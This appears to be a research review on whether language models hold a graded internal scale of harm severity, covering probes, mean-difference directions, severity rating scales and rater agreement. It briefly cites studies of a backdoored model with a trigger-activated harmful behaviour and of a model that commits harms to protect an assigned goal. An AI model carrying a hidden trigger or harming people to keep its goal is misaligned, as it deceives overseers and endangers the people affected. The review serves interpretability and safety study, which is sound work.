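# Graded representations of harm severity and perceived stakes in language models

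## What it means for a model to represent harm on a scale

Companies train chat assistants to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but harmful requests vary widely in severity. One user might ask for help forging a doctor's note to skip a day of work, while another asks for help spreading a lethal pathogen in an airport. An assistant may refuse both in nearly the same words, so a reader couldn't tell from the refusals which request was more dangerous. The model's internal computation might still differ between the two in a way that reflects their severity. Researchers can investigate this by recording the numbers a model computes while it processes each request.

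Models can rank harms when asked. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct pairs of harmful actions and recorded how strongly it favoured one as more severe. They fitted a single number to each harm, so that the gap between two numbers predicted the model's choice between them. The fitted order agreed with the model's choices in 98% of pairs, and it broadly followed the intended stakes, with 100 deaths near the top. However, this scale describes the model's answers to a direct question. A model might rank harms only when a prompt calls for it, and compute no such ranking while it reads a request for a forged note.

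A model's internals can also contain more information than its answers show. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, asked four models whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters. In all twelve comparisons, simple classifiers using the models' activations were more accurate than the models' own yes-or-no answers, by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points.

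### Reading a model's internals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. The model is a stack of layers, and each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Its value after a given layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

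A vector of several thousand numbers describes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow, and projecting a point onto the arrow (multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products) gives a single number for how far the point lies along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts as such directions, and the projection approximately measures how strongly a concept is present. If harm has a direction, distance along it might serve as a scale of severity.

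A model might not represent severity along a straight direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list graded quantities that researchers have found along straight directions, such as the latitude of places and the release dates of books. They also list counterexamples, including days of the week, which form a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which form a spiral. They argue that evidence about one property does not carry over to another, or from one model to the next. Results also depend heavily on how researchers define the property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A linear probe for severity could also perform poorly if the model organises harm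 by a related quantity.

Researchers usually search for such representations with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a property of the text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A simpler method subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. Projecting a request's activation vector onto that direction, or applying a harm probe to it, gives the request's harm reading.

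Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and each is active to a different degree on different texts. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active. Barez and colleagues describe two faults that matter when a feature's activation is read as an amount. First, the penalty that keeps the number of active features small can also shrink a feature's activation where the feature is clearly present. Second, a narrow feature can absorb a broad one, so a feature for danger in general might not activate on a text about explosives because a more specific feature activates instead.

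Steering is an intervention in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observe how its output changes.

Studies mostly evaluate a signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. They built a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC only compares positive examples with negative ones, so a harm signal can score very well even if it doesn't rank the harmful requests in a useful order.

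### Three possible answers

A severity ladder is a set of requests that rise in severity but otherwise differ as little as possible. For example, each request might ask what to slip into a colleague's lunch, with the intended effect rising from a salty taste as a joke to an afternoon's stomach ache, a hospital stay, the colleague's death, and finally the deaths of everyone in the canteen.

If the model's internals hold only a yes-or-no harm signal, the harm reading would jump once, somewhere around the stomach ache, and then stay level except for noise unrelated to severity. Researchers can check this with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists put the same items in the same order, on a scale from -1 to 1. The correlation between rung and reading should be near zero if they leave out the harmless rung. With that rung included, even a pure yes-or-no signal would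 produce a positive correlation.

Alternatively, a model may have separate topic detectors, such as one for poison and one for fraud, with no common scale. On the lunch ladder, the poison detector would respond to every harmful rung and the fraud detector to none. A detector's reading might also rise with severity within its own topic, so a ladder about poison alone could not rule out this possibility. The difference from a common scale appears between topics, where a reading of 3 for poison would be no more comparable to a reading of 3 for fraud than 3 metres is to 3 kilograms. On a ladder that goes from shoplifting to armed robbery to a bombing, the readings would shift wherever the topic changes, and a researcher could easily mistake those shifts for steps in severity.

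If a model represents severity as a graded quantity, the value measured inside it should rise with each step in severity, for fraud as well as for poison, and requests of similar severity on unrelated topics should have similar values. This is the most demanding interpretation of a "harm scale", and the one people usually assume when they use the term.

Real models could combine these arrangements, and there is some evidence that they have both shared and topic-specific structure. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports on probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm. The probes' directions occupied a space of few dimensions, and a single dominant direction captured much of the structure. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) isolates the topic-specific part. It computes one direction for each of 11 risk categories, using 100 pairs of harmful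 and harmless prompts per category, and subtracts the part that lies along a general harm direction to leave a category residual. A dominant shared direction is evidence against a pure collection of separate detectors, but it does little to show whether the shared signal is yes-or-no or graded, because a yes-or-no signal that responds to every harmful topic would produce much the same geometry.

### Severity and what it gets mistaken for

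Severity is how bad the harm would be if someone fulfilled the request. In ordinary collections of requests, severity correlates with several other quantities, so a signal that tracks one of them can be mistaken for a severity signal.

The severity of a harm is distinct from its likelihood. A request for help with a doomsday device may involve an extremely severe harm that is almost certain not to happen. Practical grading schemes often combine the two. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades model responses on a four-level scale that combines severity with the likelihood of real-world harm. A response counts as "High" if the worst case is severe, or if a moderate harm is likely. It counts as "Negligible" if the worst case is mild, or if harm is extremely unlikely. If these definitions are read literally, a catastrophic but extremely improbable harm fits both the top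 grade and the bottom one. Such a scale may work well for comparing products, but a signal that agreed with it could be tracking either severity or likelihood.

A classifier's confidence that a text is harmful is also distinct from the severity of the harm. Google's *Safety settings*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, contrasts "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. "Probability" here means the filter's confidence about the text, not the chance that anyone gets hurt. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that scores probability and severity separately. One sample response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for severity. In another sample, where the prompt asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after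 stubbing a toe, the filter gives 0.72 for the probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity. These scores come from an external filter, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence about a model's activations.

This matters for probes because researchers train most harm probes on yes-or-no labels. Suppose such a probe outputs 0.99 for both the forged doctor's note and the pathogen. The probe is working as trained, since both kinds of request are labelled 1 in the training data and training pushes its output towards 1 for each. The output estimates the chance that a request is harmful, and both requests clearly are.

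A logistic probe also compresses the top of its range. It converts a weighted sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A sum of 4.6 gives 0.990 and a sum of 9.2 gives 0.9999, so doubling the sum raises the output by less than 0.01. For a harmful example, training pushes *s* up in proportion to one minus the output. At an output of 0.99, this push is a fiftieth as strong as at 0.5, so training does little to separate grave requests from petty ones once both score that high.

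Researchers can avoid the compression by reading *s* itself, or the projection onto a harmfulness direction, which has no upper limit. Either may rise with severity, but nothing in the training labels ensures that it does. A blunt request for something slightly harmful could easily lie further from the boundary than a euphemistic request for something catastrophic. Hazenoot and colleagues faced the same problem with company reports. They wanted the score of a probe trained on yes-or-no labels to express how much of a concept a text contains, and tested this on synthetic paragraphs that mixed relevant and irrelevant sentences. The score tracked the number of relevant sentences better than a rival method's did. This tested quantity rather than intensity, and they left the comparison with human-graded labels to future work because existing datasets in their field have only yes-or-no labels.

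Severity can also be confused with harm category, the kind of harm at issue. Requests about biological weapons are almost always serious, while requests for insults mostly are not. A detector for weapons vocabulary would therefore correlate with severity across a mixed set of requests, even if it could not distinguish a minor weapons request from a major one.

Models also represent the tendency to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, by subtracting average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests, in one example a question about the benefits of yoga. Because the models already refused nearly all the harmful instructions, this method could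 hardly distinguish harm from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) later found a distinct direction for each. Refusal now also looks less uniform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals over safety and over what the model is able to do, and finds that their directions differ.

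### Decodable, matching, used

The claim that a model represents severity can be weak or strong. In its weakest form, it means that a probe can predict severity from the model's activations for requests outside the probe's training set. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

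Even availability is hard to establish from a good score, because the probe may have learned a correlate of its target. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. The probes did poorly on negated versions of the statements, which suggests that they had learned something that merely accompanied truth in the training data. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may instead detect which word is present. A severity probe that responds to the word "kill" would have the same defect. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. This identifies probes flexible enough to fit any labels, but researchers need better-controlled requests to identify probes that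 have learned a genuine correlate of the target.

A model's scale can be consistent without matching people's. Its activations might, for example, rank every chemical hazard above every financial crime, an order most people would reject. Rank correlation with human ratings measures agreement in order but not in spacing, so a model that placed one death and a thousand deaths almost together could still score 1.0. A direction found by regression on human ratings will agree with similar ratings partly by design. Agreement is stronger evidence when the direction comes from yes-or-no labels, which contain no information about degree.

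The most important claim for safety is that the model uses the scale, so that a higher represented severity changes what it does. In the choices that Jaipersaud and Creager studied, the model had to either commit a harm or lose a goal they had assigned to it. Added together, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm explained over half of the variation in held-out cases. Both measures came from the model's own answers, so the result shows that severity judgements correlate with choices, but not which activations are responsible. Steering can give more direct evidence about the activations, but Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector may affect several features at once or work through pathways that the model does not normally use.

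Whether a model's harm scale matches human severity ratings is independent of whether the model uses that scale. Its activations could encode the human ratings accurately without affecting refusal, and a model could refuse in proportion to a scale that people would find bizarre.

Testing the graded answer starts with requests ranked by severity, because a signal can't be shown to rise with severity without an agreed ranking. The next step is to identify the harm signal, both as a general direction, whose readings need comparing across kinds of harm, and as the more specific features that sparse autoencoders find. Then one can test whether the signal rises with severity, check whether wording, grammar or topic explains any rise, and compare the signal with human ratings. Severity also matters outside misuse. A nurse who asks about a drug dose intends no harm, but a patient's life may be at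 stake. A model might also represent these stakes, meaning how much could go wrong or right in the situation. Refusal comes last, because it can follow represented severity only if the model represents severity.

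## Building a set of requests ordered by severity

No instrument measures severity, so a ranking of requests has to come from someone's judgement, and there are several ways to collect it.

Experts can rate each item against written definitions. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) did this for medical advice in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They wrote 259 plausible but misguided next steps for 61 published hospital cases and had experienced clinicians rate how badly each step could harm the patient. Ratings like these are probably the most trustworthy labels available, but they take a lot of expert time, and a second clinician rated only 114 of the steps.

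Annotators can also write prompts to fit a severity level. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes 1,250 prompts that trained annotators wrote to match definitions of four levels, in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. This method gave every level at least 236 prompts. However, a writer aiming for "High" may also choose blunter words, which would make wording correlate with severity. Outsiders can't check for this because data-sharing rules keep the prompts private.

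A language model can rate severity far more cheaply than human raters can. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,801 requests that combine an image with text, and uses GPT-4o to score their severity. Raters can also compare requests two at a time, as Jaipersaud and Creager had Qwen do. This method needs no written scale, but comparing every pair in a set of 100 requests takes 4,950 comparisons.

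### Four scales, level by level

Anyone who rates items singly needs a scale, and published scales differ in what they count as "more severe".

| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest | What raises the level |
|---|---|---|
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI) | Negligible: mild worst case, or harm extremely unlikely. Low: moderate worst case, but unlikely. Moderate: moderate worst case with a real chance of happening. High: severe worst case, or a likely harm of at least moderate severity. | Severity or likelihood |
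| World Health Organization (WHO) classes, in Lopez and colleagues | None: no symptoms, no treatment. Mild: brief or slight loss of function, little or no treatment. Moderate: further treatment, a longer hospital stay or lasting harm. Severe: life-saving or other major treatment, a shorter life expectancy or major lasting harm. Death: the incident probably caused death or hastened it. | Treatment needed and lasting damage |
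| Shi and colleagues | 0: no harm. 1–3: minor and reversible. 4–6: irreversible but not fatal. 7–10: fatal or catastrophic. | Permanence and death |
| Hu and colleagues | Safe, Low, Medium and High, each combining two of the eight levels in Microsoft's Azure content filter. | Largely how explicit and detailed the text is |

OpenAI's rubric is the least suitable for ordering requests by severity alone, because a moderate harm can receive any of the four levels depending on its likelihood. The grading model is instructed to reason about likelihood, then severity, and then output a single number, but it has no rule for combining the two. The rubric also grades responses, so a dangerous request that gets a refusal would score low.

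The WHO classes come much closer to measuring severity alone. They come from work on patient safety. *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (WHO, 2009) set out to define and group the concepts of that field. Each class describes consequences that a clinician can recognise, such as a longer hospital stay. However, the classes do not cover harms such as stolen savings or a leaked diary, and they stop at the death of one patient, so a set of requests that extends to mass poisoning would need further classes.

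Shi and colleagues' scale covers nine kinds of risk, including fraud and privacy violations. Their scoring prompt has GPT-4o judge the consequences if someone carried out the described action, without considering likelihood. But the scale relies on reversibility and death, which suit some harms better than others. A fraud that empties thousands of pension accounts would score at most 6, unless the rater considered it a major disaster, while an assault that kills one person would score at least 7. The prompt also defines only the four bands, so it doesn't distinguish a 7 from a 10.

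The levels in Hu and colleagues' study often reflect what a text depicts rather than the harm it might cause. One prompt in their set states that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and annotators labelled it Safe. They labelled the model's reply Medium because it explained how the device crushes fingers, although the reply hardly puts anyone in more danger. A user's message about bondage equipment received Medium, and a reply full of advice on avoiding injury received High. Levels are also hard to compare between categories. A one-line insult containing a slur received High for hate, and a request about writing an article on executing a mass shooting received High for violence. A harm reading that agreed with these labels might be tracking how explicit a text is.

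### Why level 4 need not be twice level 2

All four scales are ordinal, which means that their numbers give only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity. Saying "twice as much" requires a true zero as well, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) treat survey-style rating scales as ordinal because nothing guarantees that the distances between their points are equal.

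If we number the WHO classes from 0 to 4, level 2 might be a complication that keeps a patient in hospital for an extra week, and level 4 is death. Few people would say that death is exactly twice as bad as the extra week, or that the step from Severe to Death is the same size as the step from None to Mild. The 1–10 stakes labels that McKenzie and colleagues use allow a finer order, but the steps may still be unequal.

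Averaging the severity labels treats the steps between levels as equal. On a 0–10 scale, a harm of 1 and a harm of 9 average the same as two harms of 5, even though only the first pair includes a death. A regression that predicts the level from activations makes the same assumption, and could fit badly just because the labels are unevenly spaced. Rank correlation avoids the problem because it uses only the order. The spacing produced by pairwise comparisons reflects how consistently the rater prefers one item to another. If a rater always puts murder above shoplifting and genocide above murder, those choices give little basis for saying which gap is larger.

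### Changing one noun or one number

The simplest way to build a severity ladder is to keep a sentence fixed and change the part that determines how bad the outcome would be. In "How do I disable the brakes on this ___?", the blank could hold "bicycle", "car" or "school bus". In "How can I take ___ from my employer without anyone noticing?", it could hold £50, £5,000 or £5 million. Another ladder varies only the dose of Tylenol a user mentions. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference between the readings must come from the word or number that changed. Jo and colleagues use the same principle to study rating scales, comparing only pairs of scales that differ in one respect.

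A ladder that changes the noun can bring in other associations. For example, "school bus" might raise a harm reading because "school" suggests children. A ladder that changes only a number brings in fewer associations, but a model might respond to large numbers in general. One remedy is to add a ladder on which larger numbers mean less harm, such as a user planning to give a relative only 10%, 50% or 90% of the insulin they need. As the percentage increases, a signal for severity should fall and a signal for large numbers should rise.

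It also helps to keep every request feasible. Stealing £5 billion from an employer would be worse than stealing £5 million, but it's also much less believable, and a model might treat the request as a joke. Raters who haven't seen the intended order should then sort the requests by severity, since the order is otherwise only the builder's opinion. Using several sets on unrelated topics, each with many differently worded versions, makes it less likely that one odd word produces the result.

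MME-Safety includes groups of requests that differ in wording but share a severity score, roughly the opposite of a set ordered by severity. Shi and colleagues rewrote blunt requests as euphemistic ones and gave each rewrite the original's score, reasoning that the same intention has the same potential consequences. If so, a severity signal should stay level across each group. But GPT-4o scored only the blunt versions, so equal severity is an assumption, and a vague paraphrase may lose part of the original meaning.

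Ordinary harm benchmarks are poor sources of requests ordered by severity, partly because many have no severity labels. Of the six earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Shi and colleagues compare with their own, four have none, one has yes-or-no labels and one uses a scale from 0 to 5. Where labels exist, requests at different levels usually differ in many other ways too. In MME-Safety, a request for information on developing a nuclear weapon scores 10, and a question about improper ways to make money in a lively bar scores 3. A higher reading for the first could reflect its topic or more direct phrasing as easily as its severity. Averaging over a large benchmark doesn't remove such differences if they vary with severity throughout.

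### How far to trust severity labels from language models

Ordering thousands of requests by severity would require machine-written labels, and the evidence on their reliability is mixed. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in the role of mental-health counsellors, with GPT-4o-mini rating their replies from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). To check the ratings, two experts independently judged 100 sample dialogues as harmful or not, and model ratings of 2 or more were counted as "harmful". The model's verdicts matched the experts' in 78–87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39.

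Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their number of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raters often agree by chance when nearly every item belongs to one class. The published percentages for one expert imply that they judged 82 of 91 usable dialogues harmful, while GPT-4o-mini judged 80 harmful. Two raters who said "harmful" that often would agree on about 80% of dialogues by chance. The actual agreement was 87%, which is about 7 of the 20 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, or roughly a third. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert 90% of the time, more often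 than GPT-4o-mini did, but its kappa would have been 0. GPT-4o-mini did poorly on the rare class, judging five of the nine dialogues that the expert considered harmless to be harmful.

This check also covers only the boundary between 1 and 2, so even a perfect kappa would not show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5, which is necessary for ordering requests by severity. When a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the same replies, the two models agreed on whether a reply was harmful in only 41–62% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Wherever they disagreed, one of them must have been wrong, although Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in how the chatbots behave.

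The clinicians in Lopez and colleagues' study gave the same class to 78% of the steps rated twice, less than the 87% above, yet their kappa was 0.72. They had five classes and used them more evenly, so chance alone would produce only about 23% agreement. Kappa rises to 0.81 if each disagreement is weighted by how many classes apart the two ratings are, and to 0.88 if it is weighted by the square of that number. The clinicians' disagreements were therefore mostly between neighbouring classes, which changes the severity order less than disagreements between distant classes would.

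Language models can also rate severity well. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 35 human annotators and found 94% agreement on severity levels, with a kappa of 0.90. Agreement on whether a response was relevant to the question was 93%, but kappa was 0.63, which they attribute to most responses being relevant. The severity result is encouraging, but it concerns the four broad levels, so it gives little support for distinguishing a 7 from an 8 on a finer scale.

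The middle levels seem to be the hardest to grade. Hu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 grade their prompts and compared its grades with the human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a grader finds most items at a level and rarely assigns that level wrongly. For hate, F1 was 0.92 on Safe prompts, 0.52 on Low, 0.53 on Medium and 0.65 on High. Sexual content showed a similar pattern. The grader's overall accuracy was 89%, mostly because so many of the decisions were easy Safe ones.

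Machine-written scores also depend on the scale. In October 2026, Jo and colleagues reported a test in which five models scored the same texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales differed in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21) and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. After all scores were converted to a range from 0 to 1, changing one of these features moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the range. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, with 29–40% of texts changing thirds, compared with 8–10% for sentiment. Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference to these shifts, and having the models reason more reduced them only slightly.

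Negative numbers caused much of the trouble for toxicity. On scales that allowed decimals, models put 12–22% of comments in the highest third when the scale had no negative numbers, and 47–52% when it did. The models appeared to use 0 for "not toxic" on both kinds of scale. If so, a mildly toxic comment might get a 2 both on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2 is near the bottom, and on a scale from −5 to 5, where it is well above the middle. Severity, like toxicity, has no opposite, so severity ratings are likely to have the same problem. Jo and colleagues recommend scales that start at the absence of the property.

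It's less clear how much a change of scale affects the order of the requests. If it raises every score by a similar amount, the order stays the same, and so does the rank correlation. Jo and colleagues measured how far scores moved, so their results don't show whether texts changed places. The results are more worrying for anyone who applies a fixed cut-off, such as "7 and above is severe", or who merges requests that different teams labelled on different scales. An easy safeguard is to label the requests on two scales and keep only the parts of the order that are the same on both.

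### Keeping the ambiguous middle

Discarding requests from the middle of the severity scale makes the labels cleaner, because raters disagree most about those requests, but it also removes the requests that could show whether a signal is graded. Suppose a researcher keeps only requests rated 0–2 and 8–10. A yes-or-no signal that switches on at 5 and a signal that climbs steadily from 0 to 10 would both separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The signals differ mainly between 3 and 7, where the first jumps and the second keeps climbing.

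Common ways of cleaning data can unintentionally remove the middle levels of severity. Lee and colleagues excluded every dialogue that an expert marked as neutral, which left 86 of 100 for the comparison with both experts. OpenAI's human reviewers rated responses as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe, and the company merged these into two classes for its main comparison, though it also published the full distribution. Keeping only the items on which several language models agree would probably remove the middle levels fastest, given how poorly the DeepSeek grader did on them.

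Lopez and colleagues kept their disputed items and gave each the more severe of its two ratings. That is a sensible precaution in medicine, but in a set ordered by severity it would push borderline items upwards. Keeping every rater's score is more informative. An item belongs in the middle of the order if everyone considers it moderately harmful, but not if its average is middling only because half the raters see a harmless question and the other half see a grave threat.

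## Extracting a general harm signal from activations

Once the requests are in order, a researcher needs to measure the harm signal for each one. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones is simple, but the result depends on which requests the researcher uses and where in the model they read the activations.

### From requests to a reading

The two groups of prompts should differ in harm and as little else as possible. "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" pairs well with "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?", because most of what the model computes about dogs and neighbours cancels out in the subtraction. Published directions often come from less closely matched prompts. For example, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection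 of ordinary chatbot conversations.

Any other difference between two such collections can also end up in the direction. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that all AdvBench prompts end in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca collection do. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything else. Vocabulary can have a similar effect. In an exploratory forum post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace report AUROCs of about 0.9 from a model that had barely started training.

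The next choice is which token to read. Each token's vector can reflect only the text up to that point, so the vector at "poison" contains nothing about the dog. Researchers therefore tend to read the activations once the request is complete. Chat models wrap each request in a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The two natural places to read are therefore the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. Another option is max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each entry in the vector reaches at any token of the prompt.

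The choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction at every layer, tested each on 50 harmful and 50 harmless held-out prompts, and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. In three of four model families, the choice made little difference because directions from the early layers onwards all scored above 0.92. In the small Qwen2.5 models, which have 24 layers, the score fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20.

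Once these choices are fixed, let *h*(*x*) be the activation vector for request *x* at the chosen token and layer. Let *μ*₁ be the average of *h*(*x*) over the harmful requests and *μ*₀ the average over the harmless ones. The mean-difference direction is

*v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so *v* is an arrow of length 1 that points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one. The harm reading of a new request is its projection onto that arrow:

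*s*(*x*) = *v* · *h*(*x*)

For example, if vectors had only two entries, the harmless average might be (1, 2) and the harmful average (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average then has a reading of 2.2 and the harmful average 7.2. A new request at (3, 5) has a reading of 5.8, a little under three quarters of the way from the harmless reading to the harmful one.

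These readings have no natural unit. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label. The average variance per entry was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, or standard deviations of roughly 0.1 and 60–80. A reading of 5 could therefore be huge in Llama and negligible in Gemma. To compare models, researchers have to rescale the readings first, for instance by dividing them by the standard deviation of each model's readings for harmless requests.

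### Mean difference or logistic probe

A logistic probe also produces a direction, but it gets there by trial and correction. With the weighted sum written out, the probability it assigns to harm is

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*)))

and training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the following total as small as possible:

−Σ [*y* log *p*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*x*))]

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the sum runs over all the training requests. Each request adds a penalty that grows as the probe's output moves away from the label. The vector *w* then serves as *v*, and the harm reading is *w* · *h*(*x*).

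The mean difference uses only the two groups' average activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a logistic probe learns from every training example, so it can find a better direction when the line between the averages doesn't separate the groups well.

Suppose harmful requests average 2 units higher than harmless ones on each of two entries in the activation vector. The first entry also depends on request length, so its standard deviation among requests with the same label is 4, while the second entry's is 1. If the entries are independent and normally distributed within each label, the mean-difference direction, which weights them equally, has an AUROC of about 0.75. The best direction gives the second entry 16 times the weight of the first and has an AUROC of about 0.93.

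Fisher's linear discriminant makes this adjustment with a formula:

*w* ∝ *Σ*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

In this formula, *Σ* is a matrix that describes how much each entry varies, and how the entries vary together, among requests with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy entries. Sadeghi and Becker note that, with unlimited data, a logistic probe finds the same direction if both groups are normally distributed with the same *Σ*. Real probes usually have fewer training examples than the vector has entries. In that case, *Σ* has no inverse, and a weakly regularised logistic probe tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two groups.

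This adjustment could make severity harder to measure. Suppose the first entry in the example varied with the severity of a request rather than its length. The better classifier would still treat that variation as noise and largely ignore the entry. A probe could therefore get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones but worse at ranking the harmful ones by severity. The mean difference does not penalise variation in this way, but it does not specifically favour an entry that tracks severity either.

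In practice, the two methods often agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions they produce using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion, the average similarity across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more.

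Llorente-Saguer compared the mean-difference direction for harm with one tuned to maximise a smoothed AUROC. They differed by only 9 degrees on average, so the fitting method seems to matter little for blunt harmful requests.

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions that ran from a discriminant to the mean difference, and tested each one for both reading and steering on truthfulness and sentiment. The best direction for steering was consistently closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading. If the same is true of harm, a direction that strongly changes a model's behaviour may not give the most accurate readings.

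### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction found this way might represent refusal rather than harm. Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. All the requests in this comparison were plainly worded.

They first recorded where the typical requests lay, treating refused harmful requests as one cluster and answered harmless requests as another. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to, once at the last token of the user's instruction and once at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has seen the entire request at both positions, but the results were opposite:

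| Request | At the last token of the instruction, closer to | At the last token of the whole prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of what the model does next, while activations at the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also examined the template tokens and the last few tokens of the request. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused were grouped correctly by harmfulness in every model.

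Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The model may have misjudged these requests, representing answered harmful ones as harmless by that point. The clusters there would then still reflect harmfulness, with some errors. Measuring distances can't rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, as the difference between the averages of the harmful and harmless clusters, and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. The two directions were almost at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different meanings.

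Their solution was a reply-inversion test. They gave the model a description of what the user wants, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told it to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model should now respond to a harmful request with an agreeable word and to a harmless one with a negative word.

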